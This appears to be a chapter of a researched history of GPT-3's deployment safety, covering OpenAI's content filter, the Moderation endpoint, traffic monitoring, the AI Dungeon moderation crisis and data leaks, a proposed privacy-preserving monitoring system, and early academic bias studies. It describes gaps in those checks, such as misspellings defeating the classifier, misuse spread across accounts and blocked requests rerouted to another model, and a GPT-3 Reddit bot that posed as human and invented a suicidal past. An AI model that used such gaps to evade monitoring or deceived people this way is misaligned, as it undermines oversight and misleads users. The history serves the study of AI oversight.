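Suppose the filter gave "unsafe" a probability of 60%, "sensitive" 30% and "safe" 10%. The log probability of "unsafe" would be about −0.51, below the threshold, so the program would relabel the text as sensitive. At 80%, the log probability would be about −0.22 and the text would stay labeled unsafe.

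OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Other languages and unsafe completions*, generally recommended that developers not show end users text labelled 2, though they could show text labelled 0 or 1. If a completion was labelled 2, developers could have GPT-3 generate another and check it.

OpenAI only advised most developers to use the content filter, but required it for approval of some applications, including the summarisers with the 150-token limit. The filter only returned a label, and the developer's own code had to block the text, so a dishonest developer could leave that step out unless OpenAI noticed.

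Even honest developers could get the threshold wrong. A developer called Osho generated a harmless list of animals, which the filter labelled 2 with a log probability of −0.35437. Joey, who answered questions on the forum for OpenAI, replied that this was just above −0.355 and therefore "good to go". A later post in the thread pointed out that this was backwards, because a log probability closer to zero means more confidence that the text is unsafe. The filter had put the chance that the list was unsafe at 70.16%, against a threshold of 70.12%. An application built on Joey's first answer would have shown users the text that the filter rated most likely to be unsafe and held back the less certain cases.

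The list of farm animals was one false positive. A Romanian developer who had just joined the beta reported another, in which the filter flagged ordinary Romanian text as unsafe. The developer suspected the word "cum", which means "how" in Romanian. Joey explained in *How does the content filter work?* that OpenAI had built the filter to err on the side of caution. That was a defensible choice, but we cannot tell from these complaints how often the filter erred or how much harmful text it let through. Developers are much more likely to notice when a filter blocks harmless text than when it misses harmful text.

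### Nine banned categories

The filter's three labels also matched poorly with the rules OpenAI introduced in November 2021. Those rules banned nine kinds of content and applied to anyone who knowingly generated it or let others do so. A developer could not tell from an "unsafe" label which rule a text might have broken. OpenAI was already testing filters for specific categories with some customers.

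On 10 August 2022 it launched a replacement, the Moderation endpoint, an address within the API to which developers could send text for checking. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *New and improved content moderation tooling*, announced that it would detect sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm. It covered fewer than half of the nine categories:

| Category | What OpenAI banned in 2021 | Covered by the endpoint at launch? |
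|---|---|---|
| Hate | Promoting or inciting hatred based on identity | Yes |
| Harassment | Trying to threaten, bully or harass a person | Not yet |
| Violence | Glorifying violence or celebrating suffering | Yes |
| Self-harm | Encouraging or depicting suicide, cutting or eating disorders | Yes |
| Adult | Sexually arousing text and adverts for sexual services, but not sex education | Yes |
| Political | Campaign material and attempts to influence politics | No |
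| Spam | Bulk messages that nobody asked for | No |
| Deception | False or misleading text, including fraud and disinformation | No |
| Malware | Attempts to produce ransomware, viruses and similar software | No |

The endpoint did not cover political content or disinformation, even though influence operations were prominent in OpenAI's first risk assessments. A likely reason is that a classifier assesses one piece of text at a time. An appeal for donations can read the same whether or not the charity exists, and an advert becomes spam when it is sent to many people uninvited. OpenAI had to look for such misuse in account activity.

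The endpoint was free for checking text from OpenAI's API, but developers could not use it on text from elsewhere. Inworld, an early customer that makes AI characters, used the endpoint to keep the characters' conversation suitable for their audiences.

### Finding rare cases in live traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI built the classifier behind the endpoint. OpenAI started with five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and divided the first three by severity. In the hate category, for instance, threats and calls for violence rank as more severe than derogatory stereotypes, while neutral mentions of a group are acceptable, as is quoting a hateful remark in order to comment on it. These finer divisions reduced disagreement among the people labelling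 the text.

The classifier gives eight scores, one for each of the five broad categories and one each for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. The researchers built it from a small GPT model by replacing the final layer, which normally predicts the next token, with eight separate outputs.

OpenAI had trouble finding enough examples to train its content filter. In a sample of users' prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Annotators reading prompts at random would have to go through about 250,000 to find 100 about self-harm.

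Public datasets were a poor substitute because they consisted mostly of short passages from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, whereas text sent to the API was usually much longer and often contained worked examples for GPT-3 to follow. The researchers struggled to find any public data on self-harm and graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write some. In one prompt, they asked for an online forum post, with some writing errors, in which a young teenage girl described a friend's self-harm the week before.

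To get real examples, they used active learning, in which a model helps choose the data that people label next. The process went round in a loop:

1. OpenAI took a large random sample of live traffic, masked personal information and scored every item with the latest version of the classifier.
2. It picked items for labelling in three ways: at random, from those with high scores, and from those with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
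3. It adjusted the mix so that common kinds of traffic would not crowd out the rest.
4. Annotators labelled the chosen items, and OpenAI trained a new version on the enlarged dataset.

A threat typed into a GPT-3 application could therefore become a training example for the classifier that would flag later threats. OpenAI also used live traffic for testing and kept about 5,500 samples as a validation set. It got consent from the customers whose data it used for training and let others opt out. Markov and colleagues do not mention asking the customers' end users, who had written some of the text.

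The researchers measured how much active learning helped by running the process twice from the same 6,000 public examples, once with active learning and once with purely random selection. In each of a run's three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 live samples, and the researchers picked about 2,000 to label. About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning belonged to at least one undesired category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, or about 13 examples per round compared with fewer than one.

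The model cannot pick out kinds of harmful text that it confidently scores as safe. Only the random part of the selection could find them, and it would do so slowly.

About 97% of random traffic was safe, so an annotator who marked everything safe would agree with an auditor on nearly all of a random sample. To check the labels, Markov and colleagues therefore audited text that annotators had marked as undesired or that the model had flagged. They also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, used it to score the other half, and looked for labels that conflicted with the scores.

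### How much the live data helped

The researchers scored their models by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged text that is undesired, and recall is the share of undesired text that the model flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, and AUPRC summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. Random guessing scores about the same as the category's share of the text, which here is close to zero.

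They trained one model on about 90,000 public examples, another with 69,000 synthetic examples added, and a third with a further 60,000 labelled samples of live traffic. On the validation set of live traffic, Markov and colleagues got these scores with ordinary training:

| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With live data as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
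| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

This is strong evidence that OpenAI learned something from running the API that it could not easily have learned beforehand. Adding 60,000 examples of any kind would help somewhat, but the synthetic batch was slightly larger and helped much less in nearly every category. The classifier went from barely detecting self-harm content to detecting it moderately well. Because the test data came from the same service, the scores do not show how well the classifier would work elsewhere, but OpenAI needed it for that service.

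The results were more mixed when OpenAI's model was compared with Perspective API, a widely used toxic-comment detector made by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. OpenAI's model scored 0.80 for hate and Perspective 0.69 on public text that OpenAI's annotators had labelled. Perspective won in four of five categories on Jigsaw's own dataset. Markov and colleagues acknowledged that each model did best on data labelled by its own definitions. OpenAI's model also beat Perspective at detecting hate in two datasets it had not trained on, one of tweets and one from a white supremacist forum, though by smaller margins.

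Adversarial testing was still necessary alongside data from live traffic, even for this fairly narrow task. Before releasing each new version, OpenAI staff looked for weaknesses that the test data had missed. They found that a "#" raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets, and that the model could mistake "I hate black cats!" for hate speech. Separate tests showed that it handled deliberate misspellings and spaces between letters poorly. Past traffic is a poor guide to such tricks if the people who wrote it had no filter to evade.

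The researchers wrote synthetic examples to correct the faults they found, but some of the faults remained. The word "gay", for example, could still raise the hate score. Only about 5% of the training data was in languages other than English, and the researchers had not rigorously tested the classifier on those languages. The Romanian developer's problem may well have continued after the filter changed.

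### OpenAI's moderation tools in 2026

OpenAI's current moderation model dates from September 2024 and is still free. It accepts images as well as text and covers 13 categories, including harassment and instructions for illegal acts, but it has no category for spam, deception or political campaigning. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company still uses active learning and trains the model partly on real-world data stripped of identifying details. On OpenAI's public test data, the model scores 0.83 for harassment, up from 0.62 in 2022, and 0.79 for hate, about the same as in 2022.

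Developers can now request moderation scores along with a model's reply, but they still have to decide how to use them. OpenAI advises treating the scores as signals rather than blocking automatically, because even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* still recommends limiting input and output length.

OpenAI used to rely on developers alone to act on what a classifier found. It now also runs its own checks on API requests and can block an individual end user over suspicious activity involving biology or chemistry, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. The block relies on an identifier that the developer sends with each request, so developers still have to stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

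## Monitoring live use, and the AI Dungeon case

OpenAI had to monitor API traffic to find out how people were actually using GPT-3. Its application reviews covered only what developers intended to do, and its content filter labelled one text at a time.

### Screening 4.5 billion words a day

OpenAI reported that GPT-3 was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day by March 2021. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so OpenAI would have needed about 37,500 full-time readers to read it all.

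OpenAI built classifiers instead. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* quotes a pseudonymous interviewee, Cameron, who wanted a world where "tech does 95% of it". OpenAI had developed a classifier for political text fairly early, to see whether anyone was using GPT-3 to write propaganda, for example about a US presidential election. Nobody told Shevlane how these tools worked, but they were very probably fine-tuned GPT models.

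A political classifier detects subject matter, which is only a rough guide to misuse. It may flag a student's summary of an election and miss a fake local news story about crime. The classifier is probably more useful for picking out accounts to review than for judging individual texts. If a tool for writing product descriptions starts producing mostly political text, someone should investigate.

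Even a good classifier leaves people with many flags to review at this scale. If the average text was 150 words long, there would be 30 million texts a day. If 0.017% of them were hateful threats, the share Markov and colleagues found in a sample of prompts, that would be 5,100 threats a day. A classifier that caught every threat and wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless texts would also raise about 30,000 false alarms, so roughly six in seven flags would be wrong.

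OpenAI supplemented the classifiers with its automatic checks on approved prompts, and staff took up harder cases at their regular meeting.

### Tracing and stopping misuse

Requests from an application reach OpenAI under the developer's key, so a thousand users can look like one customer. If one user is writing threats, OpenAI can see that the application has a problem but not who is causing it. The developer can help by attaching an end-user identifier to each request, a code that stands for the user and need not reveal a name. OpenAI can then group the requests by code, see that one person wrote all the threats, and deal with that person without closing the whole application.

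OpenAI was asking for these identifiers by the time it relaxed its review in October 2022. They depend on the developer being able to tell users apart, so they are of little use on a website that doesn't require a login. In March 2021 OpenAI listed user verification as one of the safety measures it might require before launch.

OpenAI's last resort was to revoke the developer's key. But cutting off a popular application punishes all its users for what a few did, and OpenAI loses a customer. Shevlane notes that banning a previously allowed use would disrupt the businesses that relied on it, which discourages OpenAI from doing so. More likely, the developer agrees to change the product.

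### Liam Porr's blog

Liam Porr, the Berkeley undergraduate who had a PhD student run his prompts, wanted to show that GPT-3 could pass for a human writer. In the summer of 2020 he published about one self-help post a day for two weeks and promoted them on websites, especially Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Porr wrote the title, a short summary and the first couple of sentences. He then chose one of five to ten continuations and edited it very little, according to Shevlane, who interviewed him.

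The first post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached the top of Hacker News with nearly 200 upvotes and more than 70 comments. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) reports that the blog drew 26,000 views and 60 new subscribers in its first week.

Those figures are weaker evidence of GPT-3's writing ability than they seem. A view shows that someone clicked on a headline, and Porr wrote the headlines. He also threw away at least four drafts out of five, and flaws in writing matter less in self-help than in many other genres. Sixty subscribers is about one for every 430 views, which doesn't suggest a devoted readership.

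The blog did show a limit of OpenAI's monitoring, though. OpenAI did not notice and intervene, and Porr stopped by his own choice. He told Shevlane that nothing in the posts would have shown OpenAI that anything was wrong. They only became a problem once they were on a blog that didn't say GPT-3 had written them, and OpenAI could not see that from its servers. A better classifier would not have helped, because the text contained nothing objectionable.

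Cameron said that OpenAI responded to "the Liam stuff" and other incidents by telling developers much more about what was appropriate, but struggled to put this into legal terms. OpenAI did not object to a researcher showing GPT-3 to friends or quoting it in a paper, but it did not want the same researcher to put GPT-3 on a screen at a public talk and ask it about Muhammad. Cameron thought it was very hard to write a binding rule that distinguished these uses.

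### The bot on Reddit

Porr published one post a day. In autumn 2020, someone automated the same trick, and OpenAI's monitoring doesn't seem to have caught that either.

An account called thegentlemetre spent more than a week answering questions on AskReddit, a section of Reddit with over 30 million users. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports that it posted about once a minute. A week at that rate would produce about 10,000 posts, but the report mentions hundreds remaining, so either the account didn't post around the clock or most of its posts later disappeared.

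The writer Philip Winston became suspicious of how fast the bot was posting and thought its style resembled GPT-3's. He raised this on a Reddit forum about the model, where a user called Wiskkey noticed similarities to Philosopher AI, a text generator built on GPT-3. One of the bot's answers contained the stray label "Phil. AI:" twice. Wiskkey told Philosopher AI's developer, Murat Ayfer, who confirmed that the text came from his application. Ayfer said his bot detection seemed to be broken and that he would fix it, and the posts stopped.

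Many of the answers were harmless, including a popular story about people who lived in elevator shafts. Others promoted conspiracy theories. In a discussion for people who had once been suicidal, the bot invented a history of suicidal thoughts and credited its parents, teachers and friends with its survival. The answer received 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies.

Unlike Porr's blog, the bot left a pattern that monitoring could in principle have found, because a person rarely asks for a new essay every minute for hours. An end-user identifier or a working rate limit might have exposed it, if Philosopher AI could distinguish the bot from ordinary visitors. But OpenAI had left that job to Ayfer, and when his safeguard failed, two Reddit users found the bot by reading its posts.

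### AI Dungeon and its players

AI Dungeon was a more serious case. It had far more users than most GPT-3 applications, and those users wrote most of their stories in private.

Latitude, a Utah start-up, launched AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, in late 2019. The game attracted 100,000 players in its first week and more than a million six weeks later, according to the magazine Utah Business. Players type what their character does, and the model continues the story. Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder and chief executive, gave the example of handing a dragon a pastry and then opening a bakery with the dragon.

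The game used an older OpenAI model for its first few months, before OpenAI gave Latitude access to GPT-3. It was a natural showcase for the model, which improvised a response to whatever players typed. Accepting any input also made the game about as open-ended as Project December, the chatbot service that OpenAI later cut off.

AI Dungeon seems to have been exempt from OpenAI's standard filters at first. *OpenAI and Filters*, an article on the game's help site, describes adopting those filters as one of Latitude's options in 2021, which implies that the game was not already using them. Latitude considered them too restrictive for an adventure game because they blocked sex and fantasy violence.

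Sexual content was already common. A reporter for Utah Business switched off the game's default "safe mode" and found that a story about a princess rescuing her kingdom quickly became graphic. Walton told the magazine in February 2021 that Latitude had not expected this. He explained that the developer of an ordinary game has to program each possibility, whereas an AI game starts with everything possible and its developer has to add constraints. At the time, Latitude was trying to help players avoid material they didn't want and had no plans to police their stories.

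### Three accounts of the discovery

In early 2021, some AI Dungeon stories were found to depict the sexual exploitation of children. People involved have since given different accounts of who discovered this. Wired published the first account in May 2021, and Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* retells it. Latitude later gave its own on its help site. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, wrote about the episode in an October 2025 essay for the New York Times, which DT Next also ran as *Moral hazard*.

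| Account | Discovery | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Wired, as retold by Techdirt | A new OpenAI monitoring system showed that some players' words were causing the game to generate such stories | OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately |
| Latitude | Latitude became aware that players were publishing such stories | Latitude started talks with OpenAI, which changed its content policy |
| Adler | Adler discovered a "crisis" in spring 2021 while leading OpenAI's product safety team | OpenAI debated for months and then banned erotic uses |

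Much of this is compatible. Adler's team may have been using the monitoring system that Wired described, and Latitude could have noticed published stories while OpenAI was finding private ones in its traffic. But the accounts conflict over who approached whom. Utah Business, writing about three weeks after the new filter appeared, also reported that OpenAI raised its concerns first, but it quotes Wired and may have relied on it. Latitude wrote its version later, after changing its main AI supplier, and had an interest in showing that it came forward. OpenAI also had an interest in showing that its monitoring worked.

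Latitude and Utah Business also differ on whether a rule already existed. Latitude says OpenAI changed its policy to prohibit this content, while the magazine says the stories broke OpenAI's existing terms of service. Latitude agreed with the prohibition. Sam Altman told Wired that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one".

OpenAI probably detected the stories itself, but it took a long time. The API opened in June 2020, and the new filter did not arrive until late April 2021. If the monitoring system was new, according to Techdirt's retelling, OpenAI may have had no good way to find such stories until then. Robin told Shevlane that OpenAI had been "ahead of the curve" on political content but was "somewhat surprised by" AI Dungeon. The company had built a classifier for the misuse it expected. But it could have learned that the game readily produced sexual material without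 examining months of traffic, since a reporter found that out on a first attempt.

### What 188,000 stories showed

The best figures on how players used the game came from a security flaw. On 18 April 2021, a researcher using the name AetherDevSecOps found that AI Dungeon's own API returned private stories to anyone who requested them by number. Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* confirms the breach and says that, as far as the company knows, nobody else exploited it.

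The researcher collected 343,000 stories from the previous four days and reduced them to 188,000, containing 3.9 million player inputs. The analysis excluded all AI-written text, multiplayer games, opening scenarios, copied stories and any stories beyond a user's fifth. The researcher then checked the players' inputs against a list of words. The *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021) found that 31.4% of the stories contained at least one word that people use only in a sexual context. Adding words that are unsuitable for work in some contexts but can be innocent in others raised the share to 46.3%.

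The researcher called both figures lower bounds because the list was incomplete. That is reasonable for the 31.4%, although one word was enough to mark a whole story as explicit. It is less convincing for the 46.3%, because ambiguous words could have caused innocent stories to be included. Nobody can check how often this happened, because the researcher deleted the stories and published only counts of common phrases.

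The sample covers four days and counts stories instead of people. A few enthusiasts could account for many of the explicit stories, even with the limit of five per user, so the data don't support the report's remark that "almost half of the userbase" was involved. They also don't support the claim in VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* that roughly half of the game's content was porn. The analysis did not measure how many stories involved children, or how much of the sexual material GPT-3 had introduced.

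Still, a third of the stories was a lot for OpenAI's monitoring to deal with. A filter for all sexual content would have disrupted much of the game. Latitude needed one that could pick out sexual content involving children from a great deal of legal erotica, which is much harder.

### A rushed filter

OpenAI gave Latitude very little time to build such a filter. In AI Dungeon's account, Latitude could either write its own quickly or adopt OpenAI's, and "the risk of getting shut down was real". Latitude chose to write its own.

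Latitude switched on a test version of the filter on 26 April 2021 without telling players. Some began to see the error message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and speculated about censorship until the company explained itself the next day. The filter was often wrong. Utah Business reported that a mention of an eight-year-old laptop could trigger it. One player told VICE that it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, just after a swear word, and had kept a mother in another story from hugging her children goodbye before work. Other players posted examples it should have caught but had missed.

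One would expect these errors from a simple filter that looks for signs of youth near signs of sex. An age in a story may describe a laptop rather than a person, and many innocent stories include children. Latitude made the errors worse by banning players automatically, so some lost their accounts when they had done nothing wrong.

Latitude's employees also read private stories. VICE reported that, under rules Latitude posted on its chat server, they would stop reading if a flag looked wrong. If it looked right, they might check the player's other stories for further violations. Walton said this happened in "very few cases". Latitude later wrote that OpenAI had required the manual checks.

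Human review was a sensible way to correct a bad filter, but players had thought nobody else would see these stories. Some had used the game for more than entertainment. One told VICE that it had helped them cope with childhood sexual abuse, and called it "an excellent therapeutic tool". That player did not feel that Latitude had made the changes to protect people like them.

The game's rating on the Google Play store fell to 2.6 out of 5, from as high as 4.8. Moderators of an unofficial chat server had to close it temporarily so they could sleep. Thousands of players took an interest in NovelAI, a new rival with no product to test yet, and its chat server grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members within days.

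NovelAI planned to use GPT-Neo, an open model from the EleutherAI collective, which meant OpenAI could not monitor its use or shut it off. EleutherAI's largest model at around that time had 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had about 65 times as many. OpenAI's control over GPT-3 depended on users having no equivalent model to switch to, but some of these players were apparently willing to use a much less capable one.

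### Unsafe text in the models

Some of the players Latitude banned had not written the offending text. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune the model. Latitude removed it and trained a new version, but the problem persisted. According to AI Dungeon's account, a further review found unsafe data in OpenAI's base model too, so the game could still introduce such content into a story and get the player banned for it.

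This mistake is easy to make because of how the game works. GPT-3 keeps no memory between requests, so the game has to send it enough of the story so far for the next passage to make sense. That input includes passages the model wrote earlier. Software that scans the input without recording who wrote each sentence can't distinguish a player who asked for the material from one who was trying to get away from it.

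Adler agrees that the AI sometimes began these encounters, and Techdirt's case study mentions players who saw sexual content they had not asked for. OpenAI's rules and review process treated misuse largely as something people did with the model, but in AI Dungeon the model could also start it.

Latitude admits that it failed to screen its training data properly. Its claim about the base model is harder to assess, because the account omits how much unsafe text there was and how anyone found it. But a model trained on so much internet text would probably have absorbed some, and only OpenAI could do much about it.

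### A leak from the labelling work

OpenAI's effort to detect these stories caused a further breach of privacy. On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the leak to a contractor at Taskup, a company that OpenAI's data-labelling supplier was using. The contractor labelled text so that OpenAI could learn to identify sexual content involving children.

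Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, though none of it became public. Latitude thinks the player may have typed real names and places into a story. OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the supplier.

Latitude was slow to tell its players, which it blames on poor legal advice and on OpenAI's insistence on approving its announcements. This is Latitude's side of a dispute between former partners. But the underlying risk was real, because OpenAI could improve its classifiers only by having people label examples, and each person who saw a private story could leak it.

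### How the dispute ended

In August 2021, Latitude stopped reading private stories and agreed a new arrangement with OpenAI. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would now pass it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking it. Players would get slower responses in those cases but fewer interruptions, as Techdirt explains.

This kept OpenAI's model from writing the material, but players could now get the sexual content that Latitude allowed from another model. That was arguably a fair result for OpenAI, since most of this content was legal. It also shows how narrow OpenAI's control was, because a blocked request could go to another model.

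OpenAI later stopped being Latitude's main supplier, and Latitude dropped the practices that had angered players. Under AI Dungeon's later policy, Latitude never moderates unpublished single-player stories or punishes anyone for them. The game generates several replies to each input, and if a filter rejects one for sexualising children, the game can show the player another. Nobody reviews the rejected replies, which protects players from false bans but also means Latitude will not investigate someone who keeps trying to produce such material in private.

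### The ban on erotica and the plan to lift it

OpenAI spent months debating how much freedom users should have, then prohibited erotic uses of its models. Adler writes in DT Next that "erotica itself wasn't the problem". He and his colleagues worried about users' intense emotional attachment to chatbots, particularly among people with mental health problems, and lacked the tools to manage it safely. When OpenAI published its content rules in November 2021, it explained the ban differently, saying that its system could not reliably tell acceptable adult material from harmful material. The two reasons are compatible, and both suggested that the ban might be temporary.

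On 14 October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT users' mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Fortune (2025) reported that the change could come that December. OpenAI said it was building a system to predict whether a user was under 18. If the system was unsure, ChatGPT would treat the person as a minor until they proved they were an adult. Jenny Kim, a partner at the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, accused the company of "using people like guinea pigs" and asked how it would keep children out. Fortune reported that Altman responded to the backlash by saying erotica was just one example of giving adults more freedom.

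OpenAI was in a better position to control this than it had been in 2021, because ChatGPT is its own product and OpenAI can check ages and adjust the model without going through a company like Latitude. But an age check does nothing about an adult who asks for sexual content involving children, which OpenAI would have to detect from the text, or about the attachments that worried Adler.

Adler's essay responded to the announcement. He pointed out that Altman had given little evidence that the mental health risks had gone, and he called for regular public reports, perhaps every quarter. OpenAI had just published figures on signs of suicidal thoughts and psychosis among its users, but it left out earlier figures that would have shown whether things were improving. That criticism is fair, because the claim that OpenAI had mitigated the problem implied that things had improved.

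OpenAI did not release the feature in December and was still preparing it in early 2026. By then Ryan Beiermeister, who had led the company's product policy, had left in disputed circumstances. TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax the restrictions'* described Beiermeister as a critic of the plan and called the timing a red flag.

### Monitoring without seeing the text

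AI Dungeon's players objected to strangers reading their stories. Many businesses also object to OpenAI reading their data, and some have legal or security obligations that rule it out. OpenAI offers eligible API customers Zero Data Retention, which means it doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing a request. Its automated checks still run, but they examine each interaction separately.

That misses misuse that only becomes apparent over time. Someone might probe a model's safeguards with slight variations of a request, spread a project across several accounts or pass off its parts as routine research. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August 2026, the company proposed a way to look for such patterns without its staff seeing the content. It calls the system Private Safety Processing, and it works as follows:

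1. The customer's prompts and replies stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores them on its own systems, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated software examines related interactions together and looks for signs of misuse, or of an AI agent exceeding its instructions.
3. If it finds any, OpenAI receives a limited signal giving the type of activity and its severity.
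4. The customer gets a full alert and can investigate. It can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content, for instance to appeal against a penalty.

OpenAI was testing the system with a few customers in August and planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical paper in September.

The design would prevent a repeat of the Taskup leak, since OpenAI would have no readable stories to send to a labelling company. The one exception is that OpenAI will still keep images its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material and have people review them, because the law requires it to report such material. As stated, the exception does not cover text, which is all that AI Dungeon produced.

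However, the system leaves OpenAI more dependent on its customers. A customer can look at the flagged text and explain why the flag is wrong, but OpenAI's staff cannot check the explanation unless the customer shows them the evidence, so a dishonest customer could make one up. Staff can still cut the customer off, but they would be acting on little more than a category and a severity rating.

It may also be harder for OpenAI to discover kinds of misuse it hasn't thought of, because a signal covers only the categories that someone has defined in advance. In 2021, for example, OpenAI had a classifier for political propaganda, but the company's most serious problem arose in AI Dungeon, a fantasy game.

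## Outside researchers as testers

OpenAI could also learn about GPT-3 from academics, who had no product to launch and could look for problems that the company's reviewers and classifiers had missed. It gave some of them free access from the start. Four early studies, published between September 2020 and May 2021, tested GPT-3 for toxic language, religious bias, extremism and disinformation. They came out too late to affect the decision to launch the API in June 2020, though OpenAI may have heard some findings early from researchers at the Middlebury Institute, who had used the API before the launch.

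### Access and publication terms

OpenAI ran an academic access programme alongside the commercial beta. In September 2020 it said it was starting with a "very limited number of researchers" and already had tens of thousands of applicants. It was giving priority to research on fairness and representation, or how a model treats and depicts different groups of people. Shevlane quotes an application form that also listed robustness, interdisciplinary research, potential misuse and "model exploration", the search for abilities nobody had noticed yet.

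A few months after the launch, Cameron told Shevlane that more than 15 universities were on the platform, and that at some of them senior academics oversaw ten investigators on ten projects. Even if 15 universities had ten investigators each, that would be only 150 people.

Contacts helped researchers get access. Shevlane saw one researcher complain on Twitter about not having access and thank OpenAI's chief technology officer for it the next day. Shevlane got an account after asking someone at the company for an interview. This informal route suited well-known academics but didn't help unknown ones in the queue. The problem largely disappeared in November 2021, when OpenAI ended the waitlist, although people in unsupported countries, including China and Russia, still could not sign up.

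OpenAI later used its *Sharing & Publication Policy* to list questions it wanted researchers to study. The version with this list mentions App Review, so it probably dates from 2022, well over a year after customers began using GPT-3. Under potential misuse, OpenAI asked how people could misuse the API and what "red teaming" approaches would help it and other developers deploy such technology responsibly. A line in a research agenda is weak evidence, but this one suggests that OpenAI did not think anyone had settled how to do this kind of testing.

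OpenAI welcomed papers about the API, including papers on its weaknesses. Researchers could choose whether to give advance notice, but OpenAI explained that it might want to act to protect its users if a paper concerned security or misuse. It asked anyone who found a safety or security flaw to report it immediately through its vulnerability disclosure programme.

These terms gave OpenAI no power to block an embarrassing paper, which is desirable for independent testing. They were less clear about the difference between a flaw and a research finding. Someone who shows that GPT-3 writes good propaganda has arguably found both, and might publish without telling OpenAI first. By 2026 OpenAI had dropped the line about advance notice from its *Sharing & publication policy*, but it still welcomed papers and wanted immediate reports of flaws.

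### Toxic and biased text

Two of the four studies looked at harm that GPT-3 might cause without ill intent from the user. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how easily language models produce toxic text. The researchers worked at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, both of which OpenAI named as academic partners.

The researchers took sentences from web pages linked on Reddit and scored them with Perspective API, a toxic-comment detector. They drew 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity, cut each sentence in half, and used the roughly 100,000 first halves as prompts. Five models, including GPT-3, then generated 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. The researchers scored the continuations with Perspective and counted those scoring at least 0.5 as toxic.

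GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the harmless ones. The figures for the smallest version of GPT-2 were nearly the same, at 88% and 48%, although GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters. The two models also behaved alike in a related test without prompts, and Gehman and colleagues suggested that this might be because their training data was similar.

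The 50% figure means that half of the harmless prompts led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts. If all harmless prompts were equally risky, about 2.7% of individual continuations would be toxic, which is still far too many for an application with thousands of users.

The results also depend on Perspective, and toxicity detectors like it tend to overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or uses African American English. When the researchers judged samples themselves, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of documents from the web but only 80% of GPT-2's output. Perspective defines toxicity as rudeness or disrespect that is likely to make people leave a discussion, so it would not flag a polite scam email.

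Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) used the API and the Playground to study a single stereotype more closely in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*. Brown and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-3 associated Islam with violence, and Abid and colleagues measured how strongly this affected what the model wrote. When they gave it a neutral opening about two Muslims entering an unnamed place, 66 of 100 continuations contained violent language. For Christians, the figure was 13% to 15%.

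They then asked GPT-3 to complete an analogy for each of six religious groups, 100 times per group. It matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. The researchers noted that the violence in the stories involved varied weapons and settings, which suggests that GPT-3 was not just repeating a few memorised headlines.

Abid and colleagues scored the continuations crudely, counting one as violent if it contained any term on a list, even within a longer word. The list included "shot" and "ax", so a mention of tax would count, as would one of the paper's own sample stories, in which two men order shots of vodka in a bar. This probably inflated the figures somewhat. But they applied the same list to every religion, and neither stray matches nor sampling error (about nine percentage points either way for 100 continuations) could plausibly explain a gap of about 50 points.

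The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by adding a sentence that described Muslims with a positive adjective before the prompt. They tested 50 adjectives, which on average lowered the share of violent continuations from 66% to 46%. The six best lowered it to 20%. Oddly, "calm" made no significant difference, while "hard-working" and "luxurious" worked well. The effective adjectives seem to have changed the subject, since the stories that followed "luxurious" were often about money. Abid and colleagues acknowledged that this approach might not be a general solution.

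### Extremism and propaganda

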